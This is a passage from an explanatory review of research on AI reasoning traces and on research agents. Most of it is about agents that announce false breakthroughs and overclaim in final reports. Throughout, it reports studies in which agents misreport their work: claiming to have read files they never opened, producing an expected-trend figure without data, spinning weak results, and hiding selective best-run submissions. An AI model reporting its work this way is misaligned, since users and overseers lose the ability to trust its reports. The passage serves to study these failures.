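The score is the average of the step's two effects, (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. The step seems almost redundant when the earlier steps are intact, but it can still lead to the right answer when they are wrong. If the two effects were 0.002 and 0.004, the score would be 0.003, and the paper calls steps with scores this low decorative.

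Its current version covers eleven models, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and finds decorative steps mixed in with influential ones throughout. In Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, over 30% of the steps on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored 0.005 or less. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, only 6.4% of steps on harder competition problems scored above 0.3.

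To test the score, the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and performance largely held up. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on its own pruned traces, which shortened its reasoning by 66% without loss of performance. Deleting steps afterwards shows that the remaining half is enough to support the answer, but not that the model could have found the answer without writing the rest, since a failed attempt may have led to the successful one. The retrained model is better evidence on that point because it had to produce the shorter reasoning itself.

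### Self-checks that change nothing

In the paper, "aha moments" are self-checks such as "Wait, let me recompute", so its results apply more to those than to declared discoveries. In an earlier version, which tested three small models, about 12% of self-checks in the Qwen model and 21% in a small Nemotron model were decorative, meaning they scored below 0.005. The current version still lists verification as a type of low-scoring step and gives an example from the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model, where altering a self-check changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion. Calculations, restatements and the introduction of notation can also score low.

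In a simpler case, a model calculates the side length of an octagon made by cutting the corners off a square with sides of 10 inches. It gets 10√2 − 10, or about 4.14. It then writes "Wait", proposes to calculate the value more precisely, gets 4.1421356 and rounds it to 4.14 again. Each sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

Such a check can go unused even when the answer is wrong. The earlier version tested this by altering the steps before a decorative check until the model gave a wrong answer, even though the check itself still contained enough to correct it. On its own, the model ignored the check. Steering its activations toward those typical of high-scoring steps let it recover the right answer in up to 52% of cases.

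The score is less suited to a bare announcement. "Aha, that's the key" has no numbers to alter, so the procedure deletes it, which leaves the reasoning on either side in place. The score could easily be low even if a real change had occurred at that point. A model may also silently correct a small numerical error, which would lower the score of a step that it does use.

### How a sincere phrase can do no work

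The findings of *Reasoning Theater* and *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* can both be right because the papers make different comparisons. *Reasoning Theater* compared whole responses and found more turning points when the model was less sure. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* uses the True Thinking Score, which measures what a single step contributes by comparing a response with an altered copy of itself.

Suppose a model is undecided between two options and writes "wait, let me check" four times, but only one check changes its answer. The phrase is then a fair sign that the model found the question difficult, which agrees with the earlier finding by Nyandwi and colleagues that expressed doubt mostly marks hard questions. But it is a poor guide to where the answer changed, because the same words introduce all four checks. The steering results are consistent with this, since low confidence makes "wait"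 more likely, but in most traces the answer stays the same afterwards.

Frequent turning points in a trace are therefore a reason to be careful with the whole response, and they don't make the step after any one of them more trustworthy.

### Sincere and correct announcements

An announcement that coincides exactly with a change inside the model can still be false. In the trace about n² + n + 41, the model wrote "Aha, the key is that this is always prime" after eleven cases. A probe might well have shown its preferred answer switching from "no" to "yes" at those words. The announcement would then have been sincere but still wrong, because the claim fails at n = 40. The True Thinking Score would not have exposed the error either, because it does not distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones. A false insight that pulls the model toward a wrong answer scores as highly as a true one. Both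 methods use the model's own final answer as their reference, and neither study shows that an announced insight is true.

Confident wording can also change without a matching change in accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues applied their confidence vector from the beginning of a trace, it changed how confidently the model worded its proposed answers. The traces became shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same.

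*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that does depend on the right answer. Like *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, it cuts the trace at different points and has the model finish again from each one. It samples 128 new completions per cut and calls the share that are correct the trace's "potential" at that point. If a step really solves a hard part of the problem, the potential should rise.

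Across six models, 36–62% of the correct traces on a set of competition problems contained a sharp rise in potential. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model noticed that the problem was symmetric in x and y, and its chances improved markedly. But large rises also came at steps that look trivial. A smaller Qwen model gained little from most of the difficult work on one problem, then gained far more from finding one remaining quantity and adding two numbers. Potential also fell sharply in 5–41% of the traces, often when the model took up a promising approach that led nowhere. A reader who judges steps by how important they look would therefore be wrong about where many of the real advances occur. Bachmann and colleagues selected steps by the change in potential, not by their wording, so their figures don't show how often an announced insight coincides with a rise. Measuring potential just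 before and just after each announcement would show this.

*AhaPro* gives a partial answer for 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for words. It tracks what follows visible signs of reconsideration, such as "wait", a failed check or a new candidate answer. Depending on the model, 15–67% of these signs led to a real revision based on a clue in the puzzle. Of those revisions, 47–73% reached a better position, judged by the candidate answer, the clues used and how well the two agreed. The models then failed to adopt 7.7–60.2% of the better positions. Combined for each model, these rates mean that only 6–28% of the signs led to an improvement that the model kept.

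The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two models labeled a sample of the traces, and they mostly agreed on whether a trace contained a real revision but agreed less on the individual events. The recorded reasoning of some closed models also averaged only 100 to 300 characters per puzzle, too little to be their full working. Even so, the losses are large in models with long traces. ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro found 1,084 better positions and failed to carry 653 of them into its later reasoning. In those cases, an announcement could have been sincere and correct without influencing the final answer.

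## How do research agents mistake bugs and weak results for breakthroughs?

The models in the studies so far mostly answered questions with known answers, so researchers could check whether an announced insight was right. A research agent often works on questions that nobody has answered yet. Its code produces a number that reflects both the thing under study and any mistake in the code, so the agent can't tell from a surprisingly good number alone whether it has found a discovery or a bug.

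Suppose an agent runs 1,000 experiments. In 10 of them the idea works extremely well. In 50 others a bug, such as test examples leaking into the training data, produces an equally high score. Only 10 of the 60 high scores are real, so an agent that announces a breakthrough for each one will be wrong five times out of six, even though its code did produce every number it quotes.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, uses agents for both software development and experiments. Its October 2025 blog post, *You and Your Research Agent*, notes that an agent writing software can run tests and revise the code until it passes, but research has no comparable test to show when an experiment is finished or whether the result is right. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, add that a fluent explanation with one significant result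 looks complete even if nobody ran the experiments that could have refuted it.

Some of the surprises that agents report are real. Goodfire asked its agent, Scribe, to find interesting features (internal signals) in Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Scribe reported one that responds to stretches of DNA that code for ribosomal RNA. The staff could recognise this as a real finding because human researchers had already published the same feature, but that check isn't available when an agent reports something new.

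### Goodfire's three patterns

Goodfire's staff found their agents "biased toward optimism" and described three forms of it.

The first is shortcutting. An agent that couldn't download a dataset produced a figure showing the trend it expected to find. The reasoning trace showed this openly, but a person who saw only the figure would not have known.

Agents also put a positive spin on negative results, which Goodfire compares to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one looks significant. One agent called an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of positive cases that the method finds, and a perfect score is 1. A score of 0.5 is about what flipping a coin would get if half of all cases were positive, but it would be impressive if only one in a hundred were, because guessing would then score at most about 0.02.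 Goodfire doesn't give the proportion but treats the result as negative. In another of its examples, the write-up emphasizes the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result.

The third pattern is "eureka"-ing, in which an agent mistakes a bug for a breakthrough. In Goodfire's example, an error produces 100% accuracy and the agent accepts the result at face value. On most real tasks, a perfect score is a reason to look for a bug. This pattern is the closest of the three to overconfident narration, because the agent announces that a method works when it has shown only that the code printed a number.

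These examples come from the staff's own experience and include no counts. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarizes a later case study, InnovationEval, that documents the second pattern more closely. Agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew they were doing it. Once the researcher removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

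### Four attempts at an autonomous paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI systems produce a machine-learning paper with little human help. Six agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments and judged the results. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author.

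Trehan and Chopra list "overexcitement and eureka instinct" as one of six recurring problems. The models reported success despite clear failures, and in drafts they described the work as "the first ever paper" in its area or claimed "seminal contributions". Trehan and Chopra attribute part of this to how information passed between stages. The agent that judged an experiment relied on the report written during the experiment instead of the raw logs, so any optimism in the report carried over into its judgment.

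Individual cases are more mixed than this description suggests. One project tried to improve Dreamer, a system that learns to act by predicting what will happen next. Claude Code rebuilt Dreamer for comparison but mistakenly fed it zeros in place of rewards, so the part that estimates future rewards had nothing to learn from. The rebuilt version performed 95% below published benchmarks, and the project tested its hypothesis anyway. Beating such a weak baseline could easily have looked like a breakthrough, but the judging agent rejected the experiment and rated its fidelity to the plan "Low".

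In another project, the new method and the baseline both scored almost perfectly on a very simple game. The judging agent concluded that the experiment hadn't meaningfully tested the hypothesis. In these two cases, at least, a model recognised the failure and reported it.

The successful project gives better evidence of overexcitement. It tested whether inconsistent answers from a model could reveal a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. The automated first draft emphasized the positive findings and played down degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results until people intervened. But when the detection method failed, the agent responsible for revisions turned the project into a study of why it failed, and the accepted paper reports that the method missed 85–98% of the cases it should have caught.

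Trehan and Chopra do not list overexcitement as a primary failure mode for any of the four attempts in their table. They identified the problem by qualitative observation and say they cannot estimate how common it is. They suspect that training on human preferences causes it, but this is untested.

### A run with more than 7,000 messages

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) built five tasks from papers presented at leading conferences in 2025. Each task keeps the paper's data, baseline methods and grading scripts but withholds its new method, and the agent has to beat the baseline.

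In this run, an agent based on GPT-5 had to improve the store of past experience used to train a reinforcement learning program, which learns from rewards. The researchers gave the agent a hint describing the published method's main idea, which is to train a second model to generate synthetic experience. The agent's plan reflected this idea accurately, but the generator never produced anything, so the store of synthetic experience was empty at every checkpoint.

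| Message | What the agent wrote | What the results were |
|---|---|---|
| 5245 | "Returns should improve substantially" | Returns near zero |
| 6194 | "Results will improve as long jobs continue" | Final return about 50 times below the baseline |
| 7237 | "Pipeline is in strong state" | Average return of about 17, against a baseline of 3,395 |

According to Garikaparthi and colleagues, each statement followed a code change or the launch of a job, not a measurement. The first two are predictions, and a programmer who has just fixed a bug might say the same. They would have been fairly harmless if the agent had then tested them. The third describes the state of the work at the time, when the average return (the total reward the learner collects in one attempt) was 0.5% of the baseline.

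This agent could have checked its results against the baseline scores, which were in the task description, and it could run the grading script at any time. It made its optimistic statements without first running a basic check or comparing its results with the baseline. At another point in the run, a training job stalled and kept printing the same line, "Starting GymSynther on Hopper-v2". The agent monitored it for more than 55 messages without noticing that nothing had changed.

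The researchers picked these three sentences from thousands of messages. They say that overconfidence appeared in many other runs "in subtler ways" but don't count them. Such predictions were risky because success was rare. In the main experiment, which gave no hints, the same agent beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs.

The paper reports that the agent surpassed the published method on a task about explaining predictions from time series, but it did so on only one of the two measures, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. On the other, its best score in three runs was 0.525, below the published method's 0.573.

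### False victories with an expert present

An expert who works alongside the model can catch some of these errors. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) includes an account by Brian Keith Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He used GPT-5 to simulate how burning spreads through fusion fuel and to find the density profile that spreads it fastest. As he searched for suitable settings, GPT-5 gave him results that were empty, noisy or not valid numbers, "while claiming that glory had been achieved". He also writes that it "confidently declares victory when numerical signals are still obviously noise".

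When Spears pointed to a bad result, GPT-5 was usually good at fixing it. The project took him about six hours, and he estimates it would otherwise have taken six person-months. These are one physicist's impressions of one project, but he was enthusiastic about the model and had the expertise to recognise noise.

Spears also warns that GPT-5 silently replaces detailed calculations with approximations that show the expected trend. His own account may contain one such replacement. He describes a model in which alpha particles, a product of fusion, carry their energy some distance before heating the fuel. The program printed at the end defines a function for that distance but never calls it, and adds the heat where the fusion takes place. Spears presents the program as the complete code for the plot, so either it isn't the version he ran or the simulation left out an effect that his explanation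 of the result depends on.

### Models released in 2026

All of these accounts concern models from 2025, but *Into the Unknown* (2026) covers newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had detailed instructions, substantial computing power, no time limit and up to five attempts, but every submission was incomplete or below the standard set by the scientist. One recurring fault was "lenient self-verification", in which an agent treats a limited check as proof that the whole task is done, or accepts a result despite evidence against it.

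Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that all its experiments had finished, but based it on an incomplete schedule. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four other planned runs had never been scheduled. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it hadn't met the scientific objectives but started writing the paper anyway. Both models falsely claimed to be finished or ready, but neither mistook a bug for a discovery. These cases show that weak checking persists in newer models, but they are only indirect evidence about "eureka"-ing.

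The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) struggled with a different problem, coming up with a new approach after experiments refuted their initial hypotheses. Experts had found those hypotheses cogent and interesting, and the agents handled the engineering without human help.

### Giving up after one negative result

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that research agents abandon good ideas, which they would rarely do if they were simply too optimistic. Agon runs many research projects in parallel, with separate agents to plan experiments, write code and audit the results.

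Agon's agents produced false breakthroughs. In one case, they treated a five-episode trial run as a finished result. Even five successes out of five would be weak evidence, because a method that works only 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing this (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). In another, the training error fell from 0.37 to 0.09, and the agent reported that the system was learning although its success rate was still zero. In a third, the success rate jumped from zero to 100% because the system had quietly weakened the definition of success.

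But the agents also abandoned ideas as infeasible after a single negative experiment. Sun and colleagues object that first experiments almost never work and that a subtle bug is the more likely explanation. Sometimes, after several failures, the agents gave up by declaring the project ready to write up, even though they had not finished key experiments or reached the required scores.

Sun and colleagues say agents give up early because they lack motivation. That explanation is doubtful, since the paper also describes agents that keep training the same algorithm with the same settings until a person tells them to try something else. It gives no counts for either behavior. Its two summary tables also contradict each other about premature abandonment. One lists it as a problem that the system can detect and a review loop can fix, and the other as one that the system can't detect and no current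 method can fix.

Models also sometimes wrongly conclude that there is nothing to find. Bubeck and colleagues report that the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a black hole, and after five minutes it answered that there were none beyond trivial scalings. In a new session, it solved a simpler version of the problem first and then found the right symmetries. *SciExplore* (2026), which tests how agents search the scientific literature, found that they often declare a task "unsolvable" after a few attempts and take the lack of an immediate match as proof that nothing exists. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), by contrast, assumes that agents often persist in unproductive directions and includes a task to test whether they can stop.

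### Optimism or too little checking?

An optimistic agent and a careless one should react differently when a fault in an experiment makes the result look bad. The optimist will explain the result away or look for the fault, while the careless agent will accept it and drop the idea. If the fault makes the result look good, both will accept it.

Two runs in *ResearchGym* show agents drawing opposite conclusions from similar evidence. A GPT-5 agent launched three training jobs, saw that their logs were empty, and assumed the jobs had failed. It canceled them all after 52 minutes. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, noticed that a log file had not changed since 12:57 p.m. It looked at the file at least six times that evening, but assumed the output was delayed and kept waiting for a job that had crashed. Insufficient checking explains both mistakes better than optimism does, because neither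 agent found out whether its job was still making progress.

*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) also points to shallow checking. Its agent tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write the report after a single pass. In one run, it tried to stop at a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline's.

Agents sometimes have contrary evidence and disregard it, so carelessness doesn't explain all their mistakes. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 100 research tasks, found that agents often judged their results correctly but failed to act on the judgment. In 60.8% of the analyses, the agent left contradictory evidence unaddressed. GPT-5.6 Sol similarly began writing a paper after acknowledging that it had missed its objectives. Garikaparthi and colleagues also found that agents blamed poor intermediate results on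 their settings or on too little training and rarely questioned the method itself, which is consistent with optimism.

Too little checking therefore seems to be the more general fault, though agents also seem to lean toward optimism when they interpret and describe their results. The strength of this lean is uncertain, partly because readers notice a false claim of 100% accuracy more easily than a good idea that an agent dropped after one failed run. A fair test would plant bugs in an agent's code, some that inflate the results and some that depress them by the same amount, and count how often the agent looks for the fault in each case, but none of these studies did this.

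## How often do final reports claim more than the record shows?

A premature "this works" does little harm if the agent corrects it before writing its report. But a long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so many agents save notes to a file and later read the notes instead of the original output. An uncorrected remark can easily pass from the notes into the report.

Suppose an agent tries a new method on 50 examples and gets 46 right. It writes "Breakthrough: 92% accuracy, method works" in its notes. Two hundred steps later, it reads the note and reports that the method achieves 92% accuracy. The note omitted the sample size, and with only 50 examples the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%. The note also omitted that the agent never ran a baseline, so a reader can't tell whether 92% is good.

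Researchers have documented individual steps of this path. The agent that judged experiments for Trehan and Chopra read a report instead of the raw logs. Something similar can happen when an agent delegates parts of a task to subagents, which run in separate sessions, and then relies on their summaries. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

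*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes two cases in which a faulty result reached the conclusions. In one, an agent simulated an aging battery and calculated that a certain kind of damage would be detectable only after a loss of 122%. A loss above 100% is impossible, and the figure came from a tenfold error in units. The agent didn't look for a bug and presented the result as "a critical finding" that contradicted a published paper.

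In the other case, an agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting how much energy heating and cooling would use. The network had barely learned anything, explaining 7.6% of the variation in the data when, as the agent noted, more than 60% is typical. The agent called its headline result "uninterpretable" in the review section of its report, but it still opened the abstract with the simple model's 22.4% advantage and left out the warning.

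These cases come from close readings of individual runs. Studies that count overstatements compare the final report with the record of the run. This comparison shows how often the two differ, but not at which step the error was made.

### Claims to have read every file

Smyth and colleagues built a test called OverclaimBench to check whether agents had read the files they were supposed to review. It has five tasks:

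- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a security review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a planning brief based on a software team's backlog (519 files)

In each task, the agent writes a one-page brief and states how it scoped its review. The prompts don't pressure it to hide anything. Every proprietary model in the study could fit all of a task's files in its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so context limits don't explain why those models left files unread.

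To check which files the agent read, a program first finds the lines in each file that appear in no other file. A file counts as read if at least one of these lines appeared in the output of a tool that the agent or its subagents used; a filename or command alone does not count. Claude Opus 4.8 then receives the agent's final message, its saved report, and a list of which files were read and which were not. It sorts the incomplete reviews into those that disclose the gap, those that don't mention it, and those that falsely claim to be complete.

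Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. In 409 of these incomplete reviews (52.8%), the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in 213 (27.5%) it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews and 54.6% of all runs.

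| Model | Runs with an untouched file | False claim of a complete review* | Gap unmentioned* | Misleading in total* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
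| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

*Share of that model's incomplete reviews.

The models' ranking depends heavily on whether failing to mention a gap in a review counts as overclaiming. Grok-4.6 made by far the fewest false claims, but it did not mention the gap in two-thirds of its incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or falsely claimed there was none.

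Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments service's 221 files and wrote that it had read every one, "not a sample". The only planted defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it hadn't opened.

A report can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it didn't say that it had left 85 of them unread. By contrast, in one report Claude Opus 5 specified which 74 of the 240 proofs it had read line by line and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

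### What OverclaimBench leaves out

Smyth and colleagues say an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. This is much narrower than overclaiming in general. It excludes an agent that reads every file and then calls a trivial bug a major discovery, so the results don't measure how often agents report false breakthroughs.

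The test is also lenient about reading, because it counts a whole file as read if the model read one line of it. GPT-5.6-sol read at least one line of all 240 proofs, but only 57% of the lines that the program could track. It reported that it had read all the proofs and checked their steps, and the test classed its review as complete. Among runs that read at least one line of every file, 17.8% read less than half of the trackable lines.

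Smyth and colleagues found another kind of false claim when they gave a model a single defective proof to check. In some runs, the model corrected the faulty step when restating it, didn't mention the change, and approved the proof. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line and found a justification for every step, although the faulty step had none. The model reported success without a real test, which a measure based on which files the agent opened can't detect.

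The rates probably don't apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also designed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. To check the judge's consistency, they had it classify each incomplete review eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Its verdicts mostly varied between false claims and silence, so the combined rate of 80.4% is more stable than the rate for either one. This check doesn't show whether a person would agree with the judge.

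### Missed defects

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. These percentages are shares of all the defects that agents could have reported, although Smyth and colleagues describe the result in their discussion section as the chance of missing at least one defect.

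Agents that did not mention the gap missed 42.0% of the defects. Those that disclosed it missed the most, 76.8%, probably in part because disclosures were more common in the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. The ratio of 1.8 also pools all the tasks, so differences in difficulty may affect it.

Incomplete reading explains most of the missed defects. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they hadn't. The false claim in the final report doesn't make an agent miss more defects, but it gives the reader a reason not to check again.

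### Delegation to subagents

Splitting the files among subagents should make a complete review easier. Smyth and colleagues tested this with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models, requiring delegation in 600 runs and forbidding it in another 600.

| Result | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
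| Misleading, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough and less likely to mislead the user. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception, with 45 misleading reports out of 100 without delegation and 48 with it.

Agents disclosed the gaps in a smaller share of the reviews that remained incomplete, and the number of reviews with a disclosed gap fell from 66 to 12. With delegation, agents may have completed many of the reviews whose gaps they would otherwise have disclosed, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that delegation made them less candid.

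### What developers measure

AI developers also look for this behavior and publish some results in system cards, which describe a model's testing and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its 2026 cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues don't quote rates or methods for either category, so their account doesn't show how common the problem is or whether the companies' definitions match the one in OverclaimBench.

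OpenAI has also tried to train the behavior away. After finding that o3 made false claims about its own actions, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. This doesn't show that the training had no effect, because there are no results from before it for comparison. OverclaimBench also uses tasks that an agent can complete, and a model that learned to be honest about impossible tasks may not be honest about long, tedious ones.

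Smyth and colleagues cite Ningzhi Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 coding sessions from ordinary use. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what its user wanted. Because this is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions, it can't be compared with the rates in OverclaimBench.

### Overclaiming in 800 research runs

A list of opened files wouldn't reveal every way a research report can overstate its results. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* covers more of them. Its 100 tasks come mostly from published papers in seven scientific fields. Each task describes an unresolved problem without giving the published answer. The agent has to plan a study, carry it out, write it up and review its own report. Eight combinations of a model and agent software each attempted every task once, for 800 runs.

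Experts first read complete runs without a preset list of faults and grouped the failures they found into 45 patterns. Claude Opus 5 then examined all 800 runs, with access to the logs, code and data as well as the reports. It had to cite evidence for each problem, such as a line number or an exact value, and a later step assigned the problems to the 45 patterns. Four of the patterns relate most directly to overstatement. The paper gives the count for the first, and the other counts are calculated from its percentages.

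| Pattern | Definition | Runs out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected self-awareness | The agent identifies a severe flaw during its review but doesn't fix it before delivery | 660 (82.5%) |
| Overclaiming and selective narrative | The agent exaggerates its findings while concealing negative results or failed attempts | 625 (78.1%) |
| Gap between report and code | The agent makes claims that nobody can trace to code it ran or to its logs | 484 (60.5%) |
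| Artifacts as insights | The agent mistakes a bug, an anomaly in the code or statistical noise for a major breakthrough | 419 (52.4%) |

The most common pattern isn't always an overclaim, because its definition includes cases where an agent openly reports a severe flaw but doesn't repair it. The report becomes an overclaim if the agent also leaves the affected conclusion unqualified, as in the energy forecast.

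The overclaiming category seems to include misleading emphasis as well as concealment. In the paper's example, an agent tested two programs that detect objects in images. They scored 0.015 and 0.150 on a scale from 0 to 1, both far too low to be useful. The agent advertised a "9.8× improvement". It acknowledged that the absolute scores were low, but argued that the relative difference was the reliable finding.

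A report can differ from the code's results by just one number. An agent using GPT-5 mini reported that a reduced neural network would need about 596 picojoules of energy, but its results file listed 1,191.4, the same as for the full network. The agent got the lower figure by assuming in the text that the hardware would skip the removed parts. It had not run anything that produced that figure.

"Artifacts as insights" is the closest of the four to Goodfire's "eureka"-ing. The researchers mention major breakthroughs in its definition, but they also use the category for any side effect of the code that an agent reports as a finding. In their example, a program for estimating the time of day from gene activity gave nearly the same time for every sample and was no more accurate than guessing. The agent took this as evidence about how the method works instead of suspecting its code. The 52.4%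 therefore includes bugs that agents reported as findings without any excitement.

All four figures may be high because the judge was instructed to find 25 to 40 distinct problems in each run. The average run ended up with about 16 of the 45 patterns. A judge with such a target is likely to include minor cases, so the 78.1% is not the share of reports whose main conclusion was false.

The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 across all patterns. But the researchers don't report agreement for individual patterns, and they are less confident in the group that contains uncorrected self-awareness. Overclaiming was still among the ten most frequent patterns for every system, so it isn't limited to one model.

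Invented results were much rarer and varied more between models. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs for each of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* examines whether agents invented the unsupported numbers in their papers or attached real results to the wrong thing. It uses the 135 papers that nine agents wrote for *Into the Unknown*. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of them on research integrity.

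Most of the failures were mismatches between the paper and the work it described. The method in the paper differed from the code in 52% of the judge's checks that compared them, and numbers failed the traceability checks 38% of the time. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment when the agent had run nine. The judge found values written directly into the code in only 1% of the relevant checks.

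The researchers labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors and compared the other 211 with the agents' result files. The files supported 158. Another 47 appeared in the files only as the value of something else, and 6 did not appear at all. The sample overrepresented, by design, numbers that a program had already traced, so these counts understate how often numbers lacked support. Corrected for this, the results imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the numbers lacked support and that about 81% of those appeared somewhere in the agents' files.

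Some were plausible mix-ups:

- One agent reported a standard deviation as the average error.
- One credited its new method with a score that belonged to the baseline.
- One presented the result of a single run as the average of three.

The study treats such cases as misattribution, in which the number exists but describes a different experiment, model or quantity, whereas an invented number has no source. Even the six missing numbers may not be invented, since an agent could have taken them from earlier papers or calculated them while writing without saving the result.

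The researchers conclude that misattribution is much more common than invention, but their control weakens that conclusion. They slightly altered the numbers in the papers to create values that were certainly wrong, and 88% of these matched something in the agents' files. An agent's files can contain so many numbers that an invented one will often match by accident. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of how much larger a quantum circuit had become, and the only match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. The baseline score credited to the new method is much better evidence of a mix-up, because the two quantities are closely related. The researchers don't count how many of the 47 cases were this clear.

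The newest models did better on integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents passed on none. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and could have favored its own papers. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers, it also found the fewest faults in those by OpenAI's models. But it passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, so the pass rate depends heavily on which model grades the papers.

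The human labels record where a number came from but not whether misattributing it made the result look better, so the study doesn't show how many of the misattributed numbers are overclaims.

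## How could training text teach models to announce discoveries?

A language model may have learned to announce discoveries from human writers who had good reason to announce them. Researchers mostly write up what worked, after they have fixed bugs and abandoned dead ends, so a surprising result in a published paper usually leads to a real finding. A reasoning model or research agent writes while it is working, at a stage when a person would still be looking for bugs.

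The effect could be large. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 surprising results in a year. Eighty come from faults, such as a mislabeled sample or an error in the code, which the researchers fix without telling anyone. The other 20 are real, and the researchers publish them with the word "interestingly".

| | Surprises in the laboratory | Surprises in its publications |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 80 | 0 |
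| Real findings | 20 | 20 |
| Share that are real | 20% | 100% |

In the publications, a real finding follows "interestingly" every time. If a model trained on them runs its own experiments, gets the same mix of 100 surprises and announces them all, it will be right 20 times. This can happen even if every statement the model read was true, because it learned how often surprises are real after someone has checked them, but announces its own unchecked.

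Models also learn from text in which surprises turn out to be mistakes. Goodfire's staff note that their agents can draw on far more training data about building software, such as issue trackers and question-and-answer forums, than about running good experiments. Those sources are full of odd results that someone traced to a bug. The hypothesis therefore depends on the conjecture that models write about surprising experiments in the style of papers rather than bug reports.

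### Positive results in published papers

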